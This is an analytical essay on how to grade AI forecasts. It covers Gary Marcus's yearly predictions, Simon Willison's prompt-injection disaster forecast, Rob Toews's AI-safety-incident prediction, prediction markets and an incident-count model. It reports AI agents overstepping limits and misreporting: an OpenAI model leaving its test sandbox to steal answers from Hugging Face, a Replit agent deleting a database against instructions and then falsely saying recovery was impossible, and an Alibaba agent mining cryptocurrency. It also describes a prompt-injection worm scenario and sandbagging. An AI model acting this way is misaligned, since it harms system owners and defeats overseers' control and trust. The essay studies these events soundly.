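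A fair score would include everything Marcus predicted at the time. In December 2022 he also warned about AI-generated misinformation, and two years later he judged that it had spread as he expected but had done less damage than he feared. He writes that he did not foresee chatbots drawing users into delusions.

### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus also publishes predictions at the start of each year. He made 25 for 2025, 17 with "high confidence", six with medium and two with low. At the end of the year he counted 16 of the 17 as correct. The table sorts them by what he predicted.

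| Type of high-confidence prediction | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something will not happen, or will stay below a limit | 5 | Nobody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board |
| Something will continue | 9 | Language models will still "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact |
| Other | 2 | Companies will hype AI agents that remain unreliable |
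| A reference to three predictions he had made earlier | 1 | |

Fourteen of the 17 predictions are thus that the world will stay roughly as it is. Some were close to certain, such as the prediction that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would "continue throughout the year", since complex lawsuits usually take several years. Others overlap, such as the separate predictions of continued unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors. It is hard to imagine only one of these coming true in a given year.

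Sixteen out of 17 is 94%, so Marcus would be well calibrated if "high confidence" meant 95%. But we can't tell from the tally whether he meant 95%. Even if the predictions were independent, someone whose predictions each had an 80% chance of being right would get at least 16 right about 12% of the time, and with a 99% chance for each they would still miss at least one about 16% of the time.

Safe predictions also leave little room to show skill. Suppose Marcus would have given 98% to each of the 14 predictions of no great change, and a novice who assumes next year will be like this year would have given 95%. If all 14 come true, the evidence favours Marcus by (0.98/0.95)¹⁴, or about 1.5 to 1, and by less after accounting for the overlaps. The single prediction of a chatbot-related death, at the 40% imagined above, counted for almost twice as much.

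In Marcus's defence, he was arguing with people who expected great change. He set his prediction about AGI against one by Elon Musk, who guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. If Musk's "guess" meant 60%, he gave 40% to the outcome that Marcus gave 98%, so this prediction favours Marcus over Musk by about 2.5 to 1. The list is decent evidence that Marcus understood 2025 better than the optimists, but weak evidence that he understood it better than someone who expected little to happen.

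The list is even less useful for forecasting AI failures. The only entry that resembles an AI incident is a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI plays "an important causal role", and Marcus put it in the low-confidence group, which he left out of his tally. That prediction may have come true in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, though a judge would have to decide whether the attack was "large-scale". If it was, Marcus's tally excludes the prediction that would have impressed people most.

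His list for 2026 does not predict any specific failure. It covers AGI again, household robots, new research approaches, the end of a financial bubble, and a public backlash that would make AI an issue in the American midterm elections. In the last entry, he predicts that his predictions will be less accurate than the year before, because the field has become less stagnant. He risks little with this prediction, since it comes true if the rest of the list does badly, and few readers will hold it against him if the rest does well.

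### Grading by somebody else

People who grade their own predictions choose which ones to count and how to read them. Marcus is more candid than many. In his review of 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors' willingness to fund OpenAI. In the same review, he suggested partial credit for an overstated prediction of disillusionment with AI. He also left open a warning, with no deadline, that people might someday see OpenAI as another WeWork, the office-rental company that collapsed after reaching a huge valuation.

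Self-grading and outside grading can produce very different results. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions came true, a figure from Kurzweil's own review. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%. Luu mentions the comparison in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* while grading Zitron, a popular writer who has repeatedly predicted that AI progress would stop and AI companies would collapse.

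Luu started with a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's failed predictions. The poster might have picked the worst ones, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking for right or wrong ones. He then read or skimmed the original posts and corrected ChatGPT where he thought it had misread them. He dropped predictions that nobody could prove false and those that were almost bound to be true. The Reddit list included a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Luu found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction had not failed, but Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

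He had good reason to be strict about this. If a commentator makes ten bold predictions with near certainty and all ten fail, the average Brier score is almost 1. Adding 990 obvious predictions at 99.99% that all come true lowers the average to about 0.01, an excellent score, even though the commentator's judgement about anything interesting is as bad as before. Marcus's list is far less extreme, but Luu's filter would probably remove the entry on copyright lawsuits and merge several of the entries on unreliability.

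Luu also considered how confident Zitron sounded. Zitron said that Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu would put some of Zitron's wording at 99.9999% or above, and at that level of confidence even one wrong prediction is damning. This seems harsh, since people exaggerate for effect. Because Zitron didn't give a number, another reader could translate the same sentence as 90% and give a much less severe score.

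Luu also examines a forecaster's reasoning, because a forecaster can be right by luck, and Marcus's successful prediction deserves the same scrutiny. His summary of his warning in *Wired* was that the bigger language models get, the more likely it is that somebody will be hurt. But the first death he counts, the Belgian case, involved a fairly small model. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GPT-3, OpenAI's well-known model of the time, has 175 billion. The death fits his worry about lonely people trusting chatbots better than his worry about size.

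Luu has his own weaknesses as a judge. He graded alone, he clearly finds Zitron exasperating, and he expects his review to contain errors. He suggests that several people rating predictions independently would do better. But he discloses his leanings and explains what he excluded, so readers can dispute particular decisions.

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a much larger outside review by davegoldblatt, used AI models to extract 2,218 of Marcus's claims from 474 posts and judge them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among claims with checkable evidence, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best when he was specific and technical.

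Critics pointed out, in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, that nobody had checked the verdicts by hand. Goldblatt replied that Claude and ChatGPT had each graded the claims by a different method, and that their verdicts matched on the clearest groups of claims but not on borderline ones. The headline numbers came from Claude's judgement, with no published table of evidence for each verdict. Goldblatt also conceded that it is circular for a language model to judge claims about language models, and invited readers to check samples. If two people graded 100 claims chosen at random and reached the same verdict as the AI on 90, they could estimate its error rate to within about six percentage points.

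The total of 2,218 claims is also weak evidence about forecasting, because many claims, such as "Language models make mistakes," describe the present. One participant in the discussion suggested that a true claim should count for less when Marcus uses it to support a false one. This is fair, because someone could be right a hundred times that chatbots hallucinate and still be wrong about what will follow.

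### Willison's "Challenger disaster"

Willison's forecast is about coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) observed that many programmers, himself included, let these agents run "practically as root", with almost unlimited control of the machine. Each time he does this and nothing goes wrong, he feels a little safer. He predicted that this habit would lead to a disaster within a year.

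Willison most fears prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, an agent fixing a bug might open a web page containing hidden instructions to copy the programmer's passwords. In his worst case, the instructions make the agent hide copies of them in any software packages the programmer publishes. Other programmers' agents then read those packages, and the attack spreads from computer to computer as a worm.

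Willison took his reasoning from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about the "normalization of deviance". The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her work on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights. Because those shuttles returned safely, managers came to accept the damage, until a seal failed completely.

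*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's argument that AI companies are doing the same. They know a language model will not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved. They let it take consequential actions anyway, and since most of these go well, they gradually drop human checks. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

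Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a programmer has run an agent 1,000 times without a disaster. If the true rate were 3 disasters per 1,000 runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, a million programmers who each ran an agent once a day would suffer about 3,000 disasters a day. One person's good experience therefore doesn't rule out a serious problem across all users. Past runs are an even worse guide to deliberate attacks, because the attacker decides when to begin.

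Normalization of deviance explains why precautions weaken while nothing goes wrong, and so why a disaster could be worse when it comes, but it is little help in predicting when that will be. Shuttles flew 24 successful missions before Challenger's last, and someone who understood the problem perfectly after the fifth could have predicted a disaster every year and been wrong for years. Willison has likewise been wrong repeatedly. He admits that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, that "every six months it doesn't happen", and that his Challenger forecast is the latest version of that prediction.

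### Scoring a repeated warning

How much these misses should count against Willison depends on the probability he had in mind. Suppose there were four misses, one for each half-year over two years, and the half-years were independent. If he meant a 20% chance each time, the chance of four misses in a row was 0.8⁴, or 41%, which would be no reason to doubt him. If he meant 80%, it was 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and he should have changed his mind long ago. The table also shows the average Brier scores.

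| Probability stated each half-year | Chance of four misses in a row | Brier score after four misses | Brier score if a fifth forecast succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16% | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Willison's words fit any row. "Coming soon" sounds closer to 80%, but he may have meant that the risk was too high to ignore, which could be true at 20%. Without a stated probability, readers cannot judge the misses.

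The same problem will remain when he is finally right. Someone who repeats a forecast with a true chance of 20% per half-year has an 89% chance of at least one success within five years. People will probably remember the success and forget the misses. The last column of the table counts both. With one success in five, a forecaster who said 20% each time is perfectly calibrated, while one who said 80% still does much worse than someone who always says 50%.

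Repeated warnings also need periods that do not overlap. Willison's January forecast runs for a year, but he says he makes a new one every six months, so one attack could confirm two forecasts. A scorer could avoid this by dividing the calendar into half-years and allowing one forecast for each. After four half-years of misses, Laplace's rule gives 1/6, or 17%, for the next half-year and 2/7, or 29%, for the next full year. Willison had reasons to go higher in January 2026, because coding agents had improved greatly in the previous two months and programmers were relying on them far more, but he would have needed to explain how much higher.

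Luu describes forecasters who move the date forward each time they are wrong. Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* in 1968, said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Willison at least draws attention to his misses. He wrote of his January 2025 predictions, "With hindsight I did very badly", in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*. His Challenger forecast also has an independent record in the show notes of the podcast episode where he made it, Oxide and Friends' *Predictions 2026*, so nobody can quietly change the wording later.

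### The July 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said its own unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Willison explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that OpenAI had turned off a model's safeguards for a hacking test, and that the model left its isolated test environment to steal the answers from Hugging Face.

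Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported that the FBI would not comment on the incident and that others were calling for more transparency. Willison's blog describes it as the first widely reported autonomous cyberattack on another company. Later the same month, Anthropic had what Willison called its "own embarrassing cyber incident". Jacen (2026), in *Regarding Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, discusses both events on the condition that the two companies "are telling the truth", a sensible caution when companies describe their own failures.

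Was July the Challenger disaster? The answer depends on which of Willison's words a judge treats as the resolution criteria.

| Possible criterion | Does the Hugging Face incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent causes a security failure that makes international news | Yes |
| A coding agent causes it while working for a programmer who gave it too much access | No |
| The cause is a prompt injection attack | No |
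| A worm spreads through software packages | No |

The biggest difference is the cause. Willison expected an outsider to take control of an agent, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concludes that its models resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks, so nobody needed to trick them. The scale also differs from that of the Challenger disaster, after which NASA did not fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years.

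Normalization of deviance might still apply. If OpenAI trusted its sandbox because no earlier model had escaped, it made the mistake that Rehberger describes. But the same escape could have happened to a careful company that underestimated a new model, so the escape alone does not show that OpenAI had become complacent. Anthropic's incident adds little to the case because it was embarrassing but not a disaster.

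The July escape also bears on another forecast in the same January list, where Willison predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing". He was thinking mainly of tools that would let ordinary programmers run untrusted code safely, so the escape does not refute him. But anyone who credits him with predicting the disaster should also count the escape as evidence against his sandboxing forecast.

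Willison revisited some of his January predictions on the podcast in late July. His post about the episode does not include a verdict on the Challenger forecast, which runs until early January 2027. If he had given it 30%, his Brier score would be 0.49 on the broad reading in the first row of the table and, if nothing else happens before the deadline, 0.09 on the stricter ones. At 70%, the two scores would be reversed, so the choice of criterion could matter as much as the forecast itself. Similar disputes over definitions affect the investor Rob Toews's forecast of a first AI safety incident in 2025.

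Willison could have prevented the argument by writing in January: "There is a 30% probability that, by 5 January 2027, a national newspaper will report that a prompt injection attack on coding agents stole or destroyed data at ten or more organisations." The probability and the threshold of ten are invented for this example. Under that wording, the Hugging Face incident would not count, however much coverage it received.

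## Rob Toews's forecast of a first AI safety incident in 2025

Rob Toews described his predicted event in more detail than Willison did, but readers still disagreed about what would count. Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In December 2024 he published ten predictions for 2025 in his *Forbes* column, and Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2025* reprints extracts. The tenth prediction was that "the first real AI safety incident will occur".

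### What Toews meant

Toews used "AI safety" to mean only the risk that AI systems behave in misaligned ways that people can't control, and he considered surveillance and bias separate problems. He wrote that no AI safety incident of this kind had happened in the real world, or at least nobody had publicly reported one, and that "2025 will be the year that this changes."

Toews thought the first incident would probably harm nobody, and he expected people to catch the problem before it did real damage. A model might secretly copy itself to another server for self-preservation, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on tests to avoid stricter scrutiny.

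Toews's term "AI safety incident" therefore covers different events from "AI incident". If engineers stopped a model that was copying itself, the OECD would probably record a hazard, not an incident. The false note in the Australian patient's medical record is an AI incident, but an ordinary transcription error is not misaligned behaviour in Toews's sense. So a forecaster could not find a base rate for his prediction by counting database entries.

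The sandbagging example is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the prediction. Toews wanted an event in "the real world", but a model can only sandbag when somebody is testing it. In experiments from the same month, Apollo Research had prompted models into deceptive behaviour. Toews cited these as a sign of what was coming, not as the incident itself. He didn't explain whether sandbagging in a company's routine safety test would count.

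Tests in 2025 were hard to interpret. ARI, an American policy group, describes how training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme covertly cut the measured behaviour about thirtyfold, but part of the drop may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. Apollo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned that it might be in a test in 58% of its test scenarios.

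### Three events from 2025

In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked the prediction "Wrong". He discussed one possible incident, the Chinese state-backed hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the company's coding agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. But the operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided what to steal. They persuaded the model to help by posing as employees of legitimate security firms.

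Toews excluded the campaign because people had set the goals and directed the main steps. The exclusion follows from his definition, since the hackers never lost control of the agent. Someone mainly concerned with how much an AI system can do unsupervised could reasonably have counted the campaign.

His wording was stricter when he graded the forecast, though. In 2024 he imagined a model hiding its abilities in order to advance "whatever goals it has been given". When grading, he looked for a system "formulating and acting on its own goals" against its users' intentions. A model that deceived people to finish an assigned task would fit the original wording but perhaps not the later one.

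A second candidate came from Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

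The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, lists the case as incident 1152. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also classes it as an incident, because a malfunction harmed property and business operations. The entry's AI-generated explanation calls the data loss permanent, which contradicts Lemkin's account. Toews's forecast depends on whether the agent was deceiving Lemkin or had got the facts wrong, and Lemkin considered both possible. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" doesn't settle which, because a language model can write a plausible motive for almost anything it has done.

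The closest match to Toews's forecast may be an incident he did not mention, described in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team at Alibaba. The team was training an agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, when Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, then matched the alerts to moments when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency. No one had prompted it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

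The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of the training, which could describe an agent that stumbled on odd behaviour or one that was pursuing a goal. The paper dates from December 2025, the month Toews graded himself, and gives no date for the first alert beyond "early one morning". A judge would therefore also have to decide whether the deadline applied to the event or to its publication.

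| Event | An AI system contributed to harm | It acted against its users' instructions or without any | It pursued a goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign | Yes | No | No |
| Replit deletion | Yes | Yes | No good evidence |
| Alibaba training run | Yes, if wasted computing counts | Yes | Unclear |

### A market on one man's verdict

People could bet play money on the prediction in *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, a market on the website Manifold, which treats the price of a "yes" as the crowd's probability. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's decision, even if other people disagreed. The probability was 48% in late April 2025 and 40% in late October.

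Traders were therefore forecasting Toews's judgement as well as the event:

P(Toews says "right") = P(event) × P("right" if it happens) + P(no event) × P("right" if it doesn't)

One trader offered to bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and the result did not depend on the author's own assessment. If everyone had put the event's probability at 20% and felt sure that Toews would recognise it, a price of 48% would imply a 35% chance that he would declare himself right even if it did not happen, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48. At 40%, the implied chance is 25%. Toews turned out to be a strict judge, but there was some reason to suspect he would be lenient, since the same trader had found many of his earlier verdicts questionable.

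His verdict settled the market as "no", which gives these Brier scores:

| Probability | Brier score | Brier score if Toews had said "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Toews's wording, taken literally) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 48% (April price) | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 40% (October price) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The log score for 100% would be infinite. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the superforecasters, likened that kind of penalty to "capital punishment" in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015). In the same discussion, the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained that people claim certainty anyway because someone who says 95% and is right does fine, but someone who says 100% and is right becomes the person everybody consults. Columnists also have this incentive to claim certainty.

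Toews counted five of his ten predictions for 2025 as correct. If he meant 100% each time, his average Brier score was 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have scored by giving each prediction 50%. He had counted six of ten as correct the year before, and giving each 2025 prediction that same 60% would have scored 0.26.

In Radical Ventures' extracts from December 2024, Toews's ninth prediction is that the payments company Klarna had wildly overstated its use of AI. In his grading a year later, the ninth prediction concerns robotaxis' share of the ride-hailing market, and Klarna does not appear. Toews doesn't mention the change. It didn't raise his score, since he marked the robotaxi prediction wrong, and he may have edited the column soon after publishing it. Still, readers can't check a score of five out of ten unless they know which ten predictions he made.

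### Criteria that nothing can satisfy

ProjectVictory, the trader who wanted stricter criteria, wrote some for Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, which lists separate kinds of event, each with its own probability. In late May 2025, traders gave 77% to a deadly accident involving a self-driving vehicle with a driver present and 70% to an incident involving prompt injection. A "serious incident" had to involve a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage.

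Two of the options required the incident to be "directly" attributable to misaligned agent behaviour. ProjectVictory explained that this required unambiguous proof that the system had acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals that neither its user nor its developer had intended. Another trader objected that nothing would ever meet this standard and that people would learn more about the resolver than about AI from a "no". ProjectVictory replied that the standard was strict to avoid decisions based on rumour, and that official confirmation of the AI's direct involvement would generally be enough.

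The objection is right about malice, because an investigator can establish from logs that an agent deleted a database, but not whether it did so maliciously. Under ProjectVictory's rules, the Replit case would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, a category that includes deleting important data from a live system. It would not count as a misaligned-agent incident, because nobody could prove malicious intent.

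Traders don't seem to have given the strict wording much weight. They put a serious incident caused by a misaligned agent at 47%, almost the same as the 48% for Toews's prediction a month earlier. Nearly any event that met ProjectVictory's standard would also have met Toews's, which required no damage, so the stricter option should have been priced much lower. Only a few dozen people traded in these markets, and their prices are weak evidence of the real probabilities.

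### The parts of good resolution criteria

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises forecasters to decide which event counts and name the document that would prove it. Metaculus wants questions about facts, not opinions. It rejects "When will the United States collapse?" and suggests asking instead what the country will score in a named annual report on freedom.

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has a nearly complete set of criteria for judging whether an AI system escapes control and causes more than $100 million in damage during 2026. It specifies the threshold, the acceptable sources and a deadline for public documentation, and it excludes misuse by people and harm from systems that worked as designed. Its weak point is the definition of "loss of control", which includes any operation "in ways not intended by its developers", so an expensive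 software bug could qualify.

Toews could have written: "There is a 20% probability that, during 2025, a language model will copy itself to an unauthorised computer or hide its abilities in a test, without anyone asking it to." The probability is only an example, borrowed from the trader. The sentence would also need some small print:

| Part | Wording for Toews's prediction |
|---|---|
| Actor | A language model, or an agent built on one, from any developer |
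| Act | The model copies its weights (the numbers that define it) to a computer where nobody has authorised them; or it scores lower on a test than it has shown it can, and its written reasoning mentions avoiding restrictions |
| Threshold | One completed act; no harm necessary |
| Source | A public report by the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator, with excerpts from the logs |
| Deadline | Both the act and the report fall between 1 January and 31 December 2025 |
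| Resolver | A majority of three people, named in advance, who have no bets on the result and no financial stake in AI developers |
| Borderline cases | Routine safety tests and training runs count. Experiments that instruct or pressure a model to misbehave do not, nor does anything a user requested, including a hacker |

The entry for the act replaces intention with things a judge can look up. This is imperfect because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, but two judges who read the same log should usually agree on whether it contains the words.

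It matters who resolves a prediction because resolvers often have something to gain. Toews benefits as a columnist when his predictions come true, but as an investor in AI he might prefer not to announce that an AI system had gone rogue. The creator of the market on his prediction openly reserved the right to bet in it, which was reasonable because the creator had no say in the result. In *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators who do decide the result to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities. The creator of another Manifold market, on a $1 billion AI disaster, promised not to bet. Metaculus asks forecasters who argue about a resolution to declare how many points they could win.

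Letting a crowd decide doesn't remove the problem. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, somebody proposes a result, and it becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set period. If someone does, holders of a digital token called UMA vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that a small group can sway the outcome if it holds enough tokens. If its members had also bet on the market, they could vote for the result that pays them. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that the official result can differ from what happened. For example, the organisers of the 2024 world blitz chess championship declared two winners, but the structure of the market on it allowed only one.

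### What tight criteria miss

Under the rewritten criteria, all three events from 2025 clearly count as "no". People directed the hacking campaign, and deleting a database is not one of the listed acts. The Alibaba agent opened a connection to an outside computer, but the team does not report that it copied itself there. Still, an agent leaving its sandbox without being asked is very close to what Toews worried about. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal test answers would be another awkward case, but Toews could not claim credit for it because he had left the prediction out of his *10 AI Predictions For 2026*.

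Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but a tournament can only score narrower questions, such as whether China's navy will clash with Japan's around disputed islands. Each answer reveals little about the larger issue, so he proposes asking a cluster of narrow questions about different aspects of the same concern.

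Toews's forecast could be replaced with a cluster of separate questions about self-copying, sandbagging, unauthorised connections to outside computers, and agents that disable their own monitoring. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening in a year if AI systems are becoming hard to control, and a 10% chance if they are not. If two of the four happen, the evidence favours the view that AI systems are becoming hard to control by 3² × (0.7/0.9)², or about 5.4 to 1. The Alibaba case would affect this result, although it could not affect the result of the single question. The calculation assumes that the four events are independent, which is doubtful because one badly behaved model could cause several of them.

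Margaret Levi, a political scientist in Tetlock's audience, objected that a series of separate events may not add up to the larger change. Tetlock agreed that the events don't prove the change and said they only shift its odds. Writing down the 30% and the 10% beforehand at least keeps either side from deciding afterwards that the events meant nothing.

Tetlock also suggests keeping the broad question and forecasting a panel's verdict on it. His example was whether experts on Russia would judge at the end of 2016 that the country had become more aggressive than in 2015. For Toews's forecast, five AI researchers could vote on whether a "real AI safety incident" had occurred. Forecasters would still be predicting opinions, as Manifold's traders were, but one person's quirks would matter less. If each judge independently had a 20% chance of misjudging a case, a majority of five would get it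 wrong only about 6% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the judges share a blind spot or misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, so a panel still needs written guidance on borderline cases.

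## Forecasting the yearly number of recorded incidents

Toews's prediction depended on whether a single event qualified. Forecasting a yearly total mostly avoids that problem, because one borderline case barely changes a count of several hundred, and the database's editors decide what to include. In late 2025 a team won a hackathon run by the AI safety research organisation Apart Research with a statistical model of yearly totals in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The model's median forecasts were 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030.

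### How the model works

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. A Poisson distribution describes how many events happen in a period if they occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

The regression lets μ change from year to year. In simplified form,

ln μ = a + b × (year) + c × (years after 2021)

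where the last term is zero up to 2021. The expected total therefore grows by one constant percentage a year before 2021 and by another afterwards. The team put this bend, or "hinge", in 2021 because recorded incidents began to climb steeply around then. It also gave recent years more weight and added a step that prevents implausible dips. The resulting medians grow by about 44% a year from 2025 to 2030.

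In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. With a mean of 302, the standard deviation is √302, or about 17, so roughly 95% of years should fall within 35 of the mean. Yearly counts of AI incidents vary more than this because the incidents are not independent. A new image generator can lead to dozens of deepfake scams, and one lawyer's invented citations can prompt reporters to look for others. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion and often model it with the negative binomial distribution, which lets the average rate vary at random. Its variance is μ + αμ², where μ is the mean and α measures the extra variation. The team kept Poisson regression for the central forecast and used a negative binomial process in the simulations that produced its ranges.

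A second regression divides each total among seven risk domains, such as misinformation and malicious use. It boosts domains whose share has recently surged, then blends the result with historical shares and an equal split, which get more weight in later years.

### Three years of backtesting

A backtest measures how well a model would have forecast past years. The team trained its model on data up to 2021 to forecast 2022, and did the same for 2023 and 2024. It compared the results with a naive baseline, the average of the previous three years multiplied by the average recent growth rate.

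| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Mean absolute error | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's average error was 41% lower, but the baseline came closer in two of the three years. The model's whole advantage comes from 2024, when the baseline was almost certain to fail. For example, if a count goes from 100 to 150 to 225, the three-year average is 158, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 238. That is barely above the latest total, while another year of the same growth would give 338.

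Repeating the previous year's growth is a fairer baseline. The count rose by 52% from 2022 to 2023, and another 52% would have given 227 for 2024. That is about 12 too high, almost the same error as the model's.

The backtest also benefited from hindsight. The team knew about the surge after 2021 when it chose the hinge, but a forecaster in January 2022 would have had at most one year of evidence for it. The training data for each year included incidents that editors had added long afterwards. The AIID has weekly snapshots from March 2021 onwards, so a stricter backtest could use only what the database held at the time.

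The team tuned the width of its 90% ranges on the same three years. The ranges contained two of the three totals at a width setting near 0.60 and all three at 0.686, the setting the team chose. That is weak evidence that the ranges will contain the total 90% of the time. Even without tuning, ranges that contain the total only 80% of the time would contain three in a row about half the time.

The reported range widths are also odd, because a forecast several years ahead should be less certain than one for next year. In the backtest, the average width was about 1.7 times the count, apparently the forecast count. The 2030 range runs from about 1,250 to 2,500, a width of only 0.66 times the median.

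### The result for 2025

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), gives the AIID's total for 2025 as 362, so the model's median was 60 incidents, or 17%, too low. The team made this forecast when most of the year was over. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that by October the database already held more incidents for 2025 than for all of 2024.

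How bad the miss was depends on how much random variation to expect. Under a Poisson model with a mean of 302, the probability of a total of 362 or more is about 1 in 2,000. But *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a variance 12 to 14 times the mean in AIID data on self-driving cars and deepfakes. That ratio is probably too high for yearly totals, because some of the variance comes from long-term growth, which a forecast already allows for. The errors in the hackathon team's backtest suggest a ratio of about 2.7, but they cover only three years.

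| Assumed variance | Standard deviation | Distance from 302 to 362 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the mean (plain Poisson) | 17 | 3.5 standard deviations |
| 2.7 times the mean (backtest errors) | 29 | 2.1 standard deviations |
| 12 times the mean (Abraham and colleagues) | 60 | 1.0 standard deviation |

The 2025 total is therefore stronger evidence against the plain Poisson model than against the forecast. The team showed its 90% range for 2025 only as a shaded band on a chart. If the band was as wide as those in the backtest, it spanned about 500 incidents and almost certainly included 362, but a range that wide excludes very little.

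A much simpler forecast did better. The AIID's total rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, according to Stanford's figures, and the same percentage growth would give 364 for 2025, which is off by two. The model was off by 60, so its skill score against this baseline, using absolute error, is 1 − 60/2, or −29. A score this extreme mainly shows that one year is too little data to measure skill.

The simple rule was also lucky. Even someone who knew the true average exactly would come within two incidents of the total only about one year in ten under a Poisson distribution, and less often with overdispersion. Many other rules were just as simple, and it is easy to pick the best one once the total is known. Repeating the increase of 84 incidents instead of the percentage increase gives 317, which is not much closer than the model's forecast.

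The rule's success also depends on which total for 2024 it starts from. The hackathon team counted 215 incidents for that year, while Stanford had published a count of 233 from the same database months before the hackathon. Starting from 215, the rule predicts 310 for 2025, an error of 52. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID keeps updating the totals for past years, but updates usually add incidents, so they don't easily explain why the later count is lower. The team may have lost some incidents when it matched the database to a separate file of risk labels.

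### The split by risk domain

The model was less accurate about the types of incidents. It forecast that misinformation incidents would rise from 40 in 2024 to 64 in 2025, and discrimination and toxicity incidents from 26 to 37, but Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination both fell in 2025. The model also forecast a fall in malicious use from 83 to 76, but Booth reports that it has grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other domain. The model correctly forecast a rise in problems with how people interact with AI, including delusions linked to chatbots.

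Blending with an equal split probably explains part of this. An equal split would give each of the seven domains 14%, so blending lowers shares above that and raises shares below it. In the forecast, malicious use drops from 39% of incidents to 25%, while socioeconomic and environmental harms rise from 4 incidents to 20.

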